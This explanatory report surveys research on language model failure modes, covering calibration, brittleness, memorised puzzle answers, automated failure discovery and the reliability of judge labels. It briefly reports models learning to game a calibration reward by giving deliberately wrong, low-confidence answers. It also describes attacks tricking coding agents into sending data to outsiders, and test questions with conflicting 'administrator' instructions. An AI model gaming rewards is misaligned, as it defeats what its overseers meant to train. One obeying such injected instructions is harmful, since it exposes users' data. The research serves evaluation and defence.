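Feedback can even make confidence more useful at one point in a task and less useful at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one model in three ways. Before it started reasoning, the version rewarded for right answers was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. Its confidence in its finished solutions was much more useful. A vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for a vote among all of them. Selecting solutions this way made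 the other two versions less accurate.

Training can avoid this damage. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, the model's ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128 across five mathematics tests, and it was as accurate as with ordinary training. But a badly designed reward for calibration can backfire. Suppose a model states a confidence c and loses (1 − c)² points if it is right and c² if it is wrong. On a question it has a 50 percent chance of getting right, the model loses 0.25 points if it answers honestly, but almost nothing if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models can learn to do this on real question sets. Adding one point for each right answer removes the incentive, because answering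 honestly then gains the model 0.25 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer still gains nothing.

### Is overconfidence the common form?

Most miscalibrated models err toward overconfidence. Every agent on τ-bench was overconfident, and Ma and colleagues found that overconfidence was the main problem in mathematics for all the models they examined before any further training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also describes models that grade other models' answers as badly overconfident when developers read their confidence from token probabilities. Scoring rules that reward guessing probably contribute to this overconfidence.

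There are clear exceptions besides Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The most common answer was nearly always right, even when many runs gave a different one. Models with further training were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to err in the expected direction. Scale, a company that tests AI models, found that changing the prompt altered the calibration of OpenAI's o3 on a set of school mathematics problems.

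Overconfidence is therefore a sensible first guess about an untested model, but not all miscalibration takes that form. "Too confident after customer-service tasks" describes a failure mode that an evaluator can check on new tasks, while "miscalibrated" alone doesn't specify which tasks to check or whether to expect too much confidence or too little.

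## Brittleness, or failing when the input changes slightly

A model is brittle if it solves a problem but fails after a small change that shouldn't make the problem harder. Like miscalibration, brittleness can't be detected from a single answer, because an evaluator has to compare the answers to at least two inputs. Suppose the chatbot correctly converts 40 miles to 64.4 kilometres. If it gets the answer wrong when someone writes "forty miles", most people would call it brittle. They might disagree about whether a wrong answer for "XL miles" also counts, since the chatbot first has to work out a Roman numeral.

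Evaluators have to decide which changes count as harmless before they can measure brittleness. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two judges checked whether each rewritten question kept its meaning and constraints, was natural English, and really differed in wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge objected on any point. On the remaining 262 questions, they found no reliable shift in the choices of four models. They add that wordings they did not test could still make a difference.

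Some changes are hard to classify even with careful judges. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 test questions from 100 school mathematics problems and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and new layouts. But all four did badly when the question came with a conflicting instruction, ranging from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator. Golsefid treats the original answer as correct in every case. Another evaluator might think the models should follow some of these instructions, and would then judge them less brittle.

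### Different kinds of change

A brittle model switches from a right answer to a wrong one when the wording of a question changes but the correct answer doesn't. A model can also fail by keeping the same answer when a small change in wording alters the correct one. For example, 40 miles is 64.4 kilometres, but 40 nautical miles is 74.1, so a model that answers 64.4 to both questions gets the second one wrong. An evaluator who measured only how stable the answers are would give this model a perfect score.

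A change can also leave a question with no correct answer, in which case the model should point out the problem. Golsefid found that models usually did this when a question lacked essential information or cited fabricated evidence, but tended to calculate an answer anyway when the premise was impossible.

An attacker, unlike an ordinary user, searches for input changes that make the model fail. These failures can be extremely rare in normal use, so they matter most where someone has a reason to look for them.

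An input may also be unlike anything in the training data, whether or not it resembles a problem the model has solved. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the negation of a logical formula and varied only the names of its parts. On the most deeply nested formulas, OpenAI's o1 was right 75 percent of the time with single-letter names and 62 percent with random 20-character names. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 percent with both. Renaming the parts doesn't change the logic, but long random strings are harder to copy correctly.

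### Adversarial examples and shortcuts

By 2014 researchers knew that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photo by changing the photo so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, creating what is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the classifiers were responding to real patterns in the photos that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes of complicated models or limited training data.

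A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

average of the minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

People have to specify the set Δ. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

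To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took small photos of animals and vehicles and gave each a random new label. They then altered each photo slightly so that an existing classifier would agree with the new label. A photo of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new classifier trained only on these photos was still good at classifying unaltered ones. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photos of cats.

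*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questioned how real these patterns are. Li and colleagues trained models on the fragile patterns alone and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on normal photos. On one set of photos, the models kept about 65 percent of the normal accuracy when they learned from labels, but as little as 13 percent with methods that learn from unlabelled photos. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts that work for one type of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. They suspect that storing many features in overlapping form makes networks vulnerable.

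Researchers use "shortcut learning" for the broader problem of a model relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but isn't the one its developers intended it to use. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and miss a cow on a beach. This failure can happen without an attacker, and the change that causes it, a different background, is easy to describe.

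### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

A language model can answer published test questions from memory instead of working them out. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics. The researchers turned each problem into a template and filled it with new names and numbers to make 50 versions. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent. The researchers concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

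Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They point out that the 5,000 new questions are not independent, because a model that does badly on one template may fail many of its 50 versions. When they allowed for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, compared with about one expected by chance.

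The new versions also contained larger numbers, although the original paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured this for each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

A question with the numbers 8 and 40 scores 2.5, and one with 80 and 400 scores 4.5. Once the researchers accounted for this measure, the effect of the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The arithmetic may have become harder for those models, in which case the change wasn't harmless. But all 20 models are small and old, so the reanalysis can't show how current ones would do.

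Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Results for models from early 2026 are mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, and some open models fell to zero on certain transformations. The models handled replaced words fairly well. Many of the other transformations, such as ciphers and reversed text, would slow people down too, so part of the loss comes from the extra decoding.

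In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made gentler changes, taking 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They kept the new numbers close to the old ones, which largely avoids the problem with *GSM-Symbolic*. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. But when the models failed on an invented text, they rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the real one. Familiar material therefore seems to help reasoning in some way other than by supplying a remembered answer.

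### Answering the familiar version of an altered question

With well-known puzzles, by contrast, models often repeat a memorized answer. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the last word to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, because a one-night stay that starts on Sunday ends on Monday. A model that still brings up a horse named Sunday is giving the answer to the original riddle.

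The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. The models solved 84.9 percent of the originals but only 50.7 percent of the easier altered versions. A hundred people solved 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered versions. The graders also accepted unintended answers that made logical sense, so a strict answer key can't explain the result. In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it still had a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually avoided this mistake, while each of the other models made it in more than a third of its answers.

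Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This suggests that memorization causes the errors, but famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

Malek and colleagues deliberately varied how familiar the puzzles were. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by either 0 or 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their numbers must differ by a multiple of 3 at the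 start. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

The researchers then changed 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. A third version keeps this easy solution but replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams when they meet. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the nine models on 64 sets of puzzles like this one.

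| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. The gain for o3 was only about three puzzles, but the improvement across all nine is good evidence that the familiar wording causes errors. The wording doesn't explain all of them, since o1 got half of the altered puzzles wrong and still got 41 percent wrong in the new setting. It may have recognised the chameleon puzzle even when it was rewritten about football fans, or it may have had some other difficulty.

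Correct answers can also hide this habit. O1 correctly answered that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons could all become maroon, but its proof was adapted from the one for the original puzzle and missed that the purple and yellow ones could pair up. O1's solutions to 38 of the full set of 97 altered puzzles contained material from the original puzzles, and six of those 38 had the right final answer.

These models are now old, and models that reason before answering seem less prone to the habit. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7 percent of them, and GPT-4o solved 29.5 percent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched on, Claude did significantly better on altered stories about what people know and intend.

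The newest models still have this habit. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that 8 percent of wrong answers, or less than 1 percent of all runs, either solved the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. Most of the exam's questions weren't altered puzzles, so these figures don't show how often a current model would be misled by one. A language model classified the errors, and the researchers only spot-checked its classifications.

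### When brittleness is a failure mode

A model may fail one exact phrasing of a question in every run and still get the next phrasing right, as often happened in Humanity's First Exam. It is fair to call such a model brittle, but that means only that its success is narrower than it looked. The evaluator still doesn't know which phrasings to avoid.

Different models tend to fail on the same phrasing. Where at least three models had failed on the same family of four prompts, Kelly and colleagues found that the worst prompt accounted for 61 percent of the failed runs on average. If each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt, the figure would have been 43 percent. This suggests that the phrasing has some feature that a person could identify and put into new questions.

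Brittle models can fail in different ways. Długosz and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all when the worked examples in its prompt had an unfamiliar format. Phi-2, another small model, had trouble with larger numbers, but the problem disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Both models had shown a significant change on the *GSM-Symbolic* questions, but a developer would need a different test and a different remedy for each. An attacker using an adversarial example can even choose which wrong answer the model gives.

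Brittleness becomes a failure mode once someone can state what kind of change triggers it and what the resulting errors have in common. One example is a model giving the usual solution to a famous puzzle after a change has made the puzzle easy. An evaluator can write such puzzles in advance and knows which wrong answer to look for. Models make more errors on them than on the same easy problems in an unfamiliar setting, and three research groups found the pattern in puzzle collections they had assembled separately. An evaluator would still have to test her own model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the mistake even without extended reasoning.

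## How failure modes are found and how the categories are checked

The researchers who altered famous riddles and puzzles knew which error they were looking for. More often, an evaluator starts with a few hundred wrong answers and no idea what they have in common. She has to confirm that they are wrong, sort them into groups, describe each group, and test the descriptions on new questions. A mistake at any of these steps can lead her to report a failure mode that the model doesn't have.

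### Searching for failures with ProbeLLM

ProbeLLM, the program by Huang and colleagues, automates all these steps except the test on new questions. It starts with questions from five public tests. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter then writes new ones. The main experiments used GPT-5.2 for this. In the broad search, the program picks typical examples of earlier questions and has GPT-5.2 write one on a different topic. In the local search, GPT-5.2 makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the tested model also fails on similar questions.

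The program can try only 100 new questions per test, so it has to choose which earlier questions to build on. It gives each one the score

E/N + β √(ln M / N)

where N is the number of new questions already derived from it, E is how many of those the model got wrong, M is the count for the question one level up, and β sets how strongly the program favours questions it has rarely used. Suppose M is 12, one question has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts, and another to 1 failure in 2. With β = 1 the scores are 1.10 and 1.61, so the program explores the question it has barely tried. With β = 0.1 they are 0.65 and 0.61, and it stays with the one that has produced more failures. It chooses between broad and local search in the same way.

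GPT-5.2 first describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one, so that the groups reflect how the model went wrong and not the topic. Another model converts each question and its description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering program then groups failures whose numbers are close together and leaves out those far from any others.

A language model names each group after receiving a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right, which helps keep the description from becoming too broad. In the leap-year example, a wrong answer for 20 February to 10 March 2028 paired with a right answer for the same dates in 2027 would show that the year matters.

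One group that ProbeLLM found concerns database design. Asked for a library database that avoids storing the same fact twice, a model created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books. Anyone correcting an author's name would have to do it in both places. The group's description also covers a second problem, rules that standard SQL doesn't allow. These are different kinds of error, so the group may well contain two failure modes.

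The 12 models in the main experiment got between 31 and 90 percent of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. These error rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program builds on questions that led to failures. It found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with two among that model's failures on the original tests. But the new groups averaged 14 failures each and the old ones 114, so part of the increase may come from sorting the errors into smaller groups.

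Huang and colleagues treat the number of failure groups as a sign of how varied a model's failures are. That number fell from 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 5 for GPT-5.2. But for small Mistral models it was 16 in both September 2023 and December 2025, even though the error rate fell from 81 to 57 percent. The number also depends on which model writes the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31 percent wrong, and its failures fell into 6 groups. When Llama 3.3 wrote them, Gemini got 56 percent wrong, with failures in 11 groups. Llama is the weaker of the two, so some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions.

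Five annotators checked the groups by looking at five failures at a time, four from one group and one from another. They picked the odd one out 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also rated the group descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they compared each description only with failures from its own group, so a high rating doesn't show that the description predicts new failures.

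### Checking that the failures are real

ProbeLLM uses only questions with checkable answers, but some of its reference answers are wrong. The annotators accepted the reference answer for 93.6 percent of the questions. If the reference answers to the other 6.4 percent were all wrong, and each counted as a failure, those questions would make up 18 percent of the failures of a model with an apparent error rate of 36 percent.

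A judge model can also report failures that didn't happen and miss real ones. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) describes attempts to trick coding agents into sending data to an outsider. For one type of attack, the judge reported that between 73 and 100 percent of attempts had succeeded, depending on the agent, but the test environment's log contained no network command from any of the 210 runs. The agents had only written out or described the malicious script. For another type, the judge reported no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the log showed that the agent had run the network command in 30 percent of runs.

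Rerunning failed cases helps to remove flukes, though it doesn't reveal errors in the answer key. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of two models that answer questions about images, reran every failure of one type and an equal number of similar cases that the models had passed. About 90 percent of the failures recurred, and fewer than 1 percent of the passed cases failed. The passed cases are needed for comparison because a model that fails half the time would also repeat many of its failures.

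### Grouping questions by which models fail them

Saban's method groups questions by which models get them wrong. If two models fail both a mathematics problem and a science question, and all the others pass both, the two questions probably belong in the same group. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six public tests, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four newer models had failed. The method sorted these into 25 groups, also giving a small weight to similarity in wording. Most groups combined tasks from more than one test.

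To check whether the groups apply to other models, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to estimate which groups the omitted model was worst at. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, measures how well the estimated ranking matches the true one. With 50 tasks spread over the groups, τ was 0.81, so about 90 percent of pairs were in the right order. With 50 random tasks, it was 0.34, or about 67 percent. The advantage disappeared in larger samples. With 500 tasks, the groups gave a τ of 0.82, while a method that picks the tasks with the most uncertain results reached 1.00.

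Some of these groups may reflect faulty scoring. All four newer models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of short, basic Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet are very unlikely to fail nine out of ten basic exercises when scored correctly. Saban's check on omitted models would not detect a scoring fault, because the fault makes every model fail the same tasks.

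The number of groups is also uncertain. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the tests, so more than half of the table of passes and failures was missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average result and got 25 groups. Filling the gaps with zeros instead produced 10 groups.

### A catalogue of errors across 83 models

Knowing that many models share a failure reveals little about what they did wrong. Finding that out requires reading their answers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used the open language model gpt-oss-120b to read about a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 sets of questions, roughly 7,000 in all. For each failure, gpt-oss-120b compared the wrong answer with the reference answer and up to three right answers from other models, identified the first major error, and gave it a short label. It then combined the labels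 into 17 categories and assigned each failure to one of them.

The most common category was leaving out something the question required, at 15.6 percent, followed by misunderstanding the task at 11.5 percent and faulty logic at 9.1 percent. False facts, which researchers discuss far more than omissions, made up 5.7 percent. On three difficult tests that emphasise reasoning, about 44 percent of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculating or miscounting. All these percentages depend on the choice of questions, since fourteen of the 35 sets test whether models can call software functions correctly and eight are about medicine.

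Many failures could fit more than one category. One user asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but didn't list the other ingredients. The catalogue lists this as an omission, although someone else could reasonably say the model misunderstood the question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that a single mistake can have several underlying problems.

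The researchers tested the catalogue by asking another model to choose between a failure's assigned category and a random alternative. It chose the assigned category 92 percent of the time. This is an easy test, because a random alternative such as "unit conversion error" is often obviously wrong. In a harder test, the researchers reworded the instructions and labelled the failures again. They compared 100 cases by hand, and in 25 of them the new label described a different error. The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. A new list made from a larger sample with reworded instructions matched 88 percent of the original categories, though a list made by a smaller model from half the original sample matched only 52 percent.

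The 17 categories are useful for deciding what to investigate, but like "hallucination", most of them name a form of error without a condition.

### Why a description needs fresh questions

An evaluator who has found a condition still has to rule out coincidence, especially if the group is small. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of its answers wrong completely at random, and a program proposes 200 groups of ten questions. The chance that any one group contains at least four errors is

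1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ + 120 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁷) = 0.0128

or about 1.3 percent. Among 200 groups, she should therefore expect two or three with an error rate of 40 percent or more.

A researcher who finds groups of ten questions with four errors each can test them by describing each group and writing ten new questions to fit the description. If the original errors clustered by chance, the new questions have only a 1.3 percent chance of producing at least four errors. A real failure mode with a 50 percent error rate would produce that many 83 percent of the time. Rerunning the original questions would show only whether the model still fails the same four.

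Repantis and colleagues measured how much checking patterns against a second set of questions reduces false findings. They shuffled a model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern their method found had to be false. On a test with 41 candidate descriptions, the method found at least one false pattern in 23 percent of the shuffles. When the pattern also had to appear in the second set, this fell to 8.5 percent. A standard statistical correction for testing many descriptions at once lowered the rate to 4.6 percent on its own and 1.4 percent combined with the second set.

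Descriptions that pass can still overlap. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in their lookup experiment, but they treat five of them as signs of one common pattern because all five involved long chains of lookups. *HiBug2* (2025), a study of image-recognition models, found that repairing one group of errors also improved accuracy on groups that shared some of its features. A developer who counted each group as a separate failure mode would have overestimated the number of problems to fix.

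### When a failure fits two categories

Even with fresh questions, someone has to decide whether the new errors have the form the description predicts. Beesetty (2026) tried to measure one form of error in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* and found that the results depended heavily on the labelling method.

Beesetty gave 12 models 22 school mathematics problems, built from eight basic types, in a total of 11 languages. After 60 records with technical faults were excluded, 2,316 graded answers remained, of which 1,546 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 read each answer and looked for evidence of several kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies an important part of the problem, such as a rate that changes halfway through, and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest of the solution. A third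 category covered broken formatting, and a fourth covered the remaining failures.

Half of the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. The software gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match, so the counts depend on that order. For example, if three of ten failures show only collapse, two show only drift, and five show both, testing for collapse first gives eight collapses and two drifts. Testing for drift first gives three collapses and seven drifts.

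The same thing happened with the real data. Collapse was the most common category for all 12 models when the software tested for it first, but drift was the most common for 11 of them when drift came first. Across the six orders that could make a difference, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent. That 50-point range is about equal to the share of failures that fit both categories, because the software assigns those failures to whichever category it tests first.

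*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, also found overlapping categories. Of the runs tagged for statistical malpractice, 92 percent were also tagged for overclaiming. The paper suggests that both can come from a habit of finishing the report even when the work is incomplete, in which case the two tags would describe a single failure mode.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

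To check the labels, Beesetty asked native speakers of all 11 languages to read 179 of the answers. They almost always agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 about whether an answer was right. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The table compares their decisions with Claude's.

| | Native speaker: collapse | Native speaker: not collapse |
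|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 failures, or 50.7 percent. But two raters who labelled failures at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude chose collapse for 94 of the 142 failures (66.2 percent) and the native speakers for 52 (36.6 percent). By chance, both would choose it 0.662 × 0.366 of the time, and both would reject it 0.338 × 0.634 of the time. These add up to 0.457, so

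κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

Kappa was 0.93 for whether the answer was right. Beesetty found the same contrast when comparing two other models with Claude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.92 for whether the answer was right but 0.35 for collapse, and Qwen2.5-32b had 0.85 and 0.05.

When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. Saban had two OpenAI models label the type of failure in 15 groups from an earlier version of *FailureScope*. They agreed on 11 of the 15, but kappa was only 0.25, because their labels would have matched about 64 percent of the time by chance. Other measures, such as Gwet's AC2, are less sensitive to such imbalances. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses AC2 and reports agreement of only 0.588 between two people who rated the quality of 11 sets of error categories. Beesetty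 tried a related measure and got 0.015 for collapse, so imbalance doesn't explain the disagreement there.

### How aligned instructions repaired the labels

A low kappa could mean that the category is too vague or that one rater is applying it differently. Beesetty therefore had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 failures. These second raters marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of people agreed fairly well (κ = 0.66), but neither agreed with Claude (κ below 0.1). People could apply the category consistently, so the problem was how Claude applied it.

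Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions the people had received. On the 106 failures where everyone gave a clear answer, the model's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The model now labeled 44 percent of them as collapse, close to the people's 41 to 42 percent.

The original instructions differed in four ways. They used a broader definition, which included details the model had invented, and required evidence of every category instead of a single yes or no. They contained no example, and they told Claude to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The people and the model also saw the same example in the new instructions, which may have led them to read the category too narrowly.

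### A faulty test question that looked like a model failure

In the original comparison, Claude chose collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers. When Beesetty divided the failures by problem, the ratio was 4.18 for two of the problems and 1.17 for the rest. Both of those problems involve a man called Ibrahim whose dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". If his puppies are counted as spotted, 801 of the 900 puppies (89 percent) have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so only 99 puppies (11 percent) are known to have them.

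All 12 models scored zero on these problems in Bengali and Chinese, and the Bengali solutions gave 11 percent as the answer. Under its original instructions, Claude labelled 27 of the 32 failures in the sample as collapse, while the two groups of people labelled four and eight that way. One native speaker wrote, without being asked, that a model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots. The translation fault explains only part of the disagreement, since Claude also chose collapse much more often than people did on the correctly translated versions. However, most of those versions were in Telugu, and Beesetty had rated the Telugu answers personally.

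An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had already found other faults. In one Chinese problem, the translation had replaced eight vacant apartments in each of five buildings with every apartment, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. But the comparison couldn't detect the missing spots because all the numbers were still there.

### Comparing failure-mode percentages across models

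Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares how often different models fail in a particular way:

- Change the order in which the software tests the categories. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category instead.
- Report how many failures fit more than one category.
- Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. In Beesetty's first six languages, Claude and the native speakers chose collapse almost equally often (62 and 59 percent), because these were the languages in which the models did best.
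- If a judge model chooses a category more often than people do, find out which questions cause the difference before reporting it as a general tendency.

The study covers eight types of problem, one category and one judge, so other categories may be more or less reliable. But the order of the tests can affect any system that gives each failure only one label, and it can reverse a comparison between models. When collapse was tested first, it made up 66 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures and 62.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's. If drift were tested first, collapse would make up about 36 and 52 percent, because far more of Haiku's failures fit both categories. Each model had only about 60 failures, so a difference of up to 17 percentage points could be chance. Sonnet 5 was also judging its own answers.

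Failure-mode percentages are therefore comparable across models only if the models answered the same verified questions and the same judge labelled their failures under the same instructions. The judge's labels should also match human labels for each model, since the judge may label clear answers more accurately than muddled ones. The report must include the number of questions as well as the number of failures. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the first gets 20 wrong, including 10 miscalculations, while the second gets 100 wrong, including 30 miscalculations. The second model miscalculates three times as often, even though miscalculation accounts for only 30 percent of its failures, compared with 50 percent of the first model's.

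## Tracing a failure mode to design, data, objective or integration

An evaluator can describe a failure mode accurately, confirm it on fresh questions and still not know what causes it. The cause may be the system's design, such as the way it cuts text into tokens, or its training data. It may also be the objective, meaning what the training rewarded, or integration, meaning how the model is connected to documents, tools, other models and the software that delivers its answers.

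### What would show a cause

To test a suspected cause, an evaluator changes only that factor and checks whether the failure becomes rarer while other errors stay as common as before. Suppose she suspects that the chatbot with the leap-year error overlooks which years are leap years. She adds a sentence to every question saying whether the year is a leap year. The error rate on intervals that cross the end of February in a leap year falls from 50 to 10 percent, and the rate on all other questions falls from 7.4 to 7 percent. The leap-year errors fell much more than the others, so the missing fact contributes to this failure in particular.

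She should compare proportions as well as percentage points. If the extra sentence just made the chatbot more careful and halved all its errors, the leap-year error rate would fall by 25 points and the other rate by only 3.7, which could look like an effect specific to leap years. She can also try a sentence of similar length that shouldn't help, such as "1 January 2028 is a Saturday". If that reduces the errors just as much, the leap-year information wasn't what mattered.

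Even with a clean result, the evaluator knows only that the chatbot does better when someone supplies the fact, not why it fails to supply the fact on its own. The training text may mention leap years too rarely, or the model may have learned about them but not use what it learned.

A label such as "reasoning error" doesn't settle that question either, because it only describes where the answer seems to go wrong. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 20 February and 10 March without giving a year. The chatbot assumes 2027 and correctly answers 18 for that year. A grader who has 2028 in mind marks the answer wrong and labels it a reasoning error, though the fault is in the question. Vinay describes this and other misdiagnoses as frequent. Engineers blame an unreliable model when its instructions contradict each other, or blame its logic when an outside tool has broken down. Conversely,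 they search a tool for faults when the model has called a function that doesn't exist.

A successful fix doesn't prove what caused a failure. A calendar program would eliminate a leap-year error whatever had caused it, and many fixes change several things at once.

### Design: tokens and the miscounting of letters

For years the standard example of a design fault was that language models couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split the word into "straw" and "berry", so the model receives no separate letters. The same explanation is given for the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

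In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the tokens but not the letters. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to count a letter in random strings made from two letters. In some prompts the letters ran together, so the tokeniser merged them into larger pieces. In others, separators gave each letter its own token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model counted the letter *a*, with 1,000 strings for each figure.

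| Length and format | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, run together | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| 10–20 letters, separate tokens | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 30–40 letters, run together | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 30–40 letters, separate tokens | 7.9 | 56.1 |

The errors also changed. When the letters ran together, every wrong count was too low and the model often answered zero, but when each letter had its own token, most wrong counts were only one to three too low.

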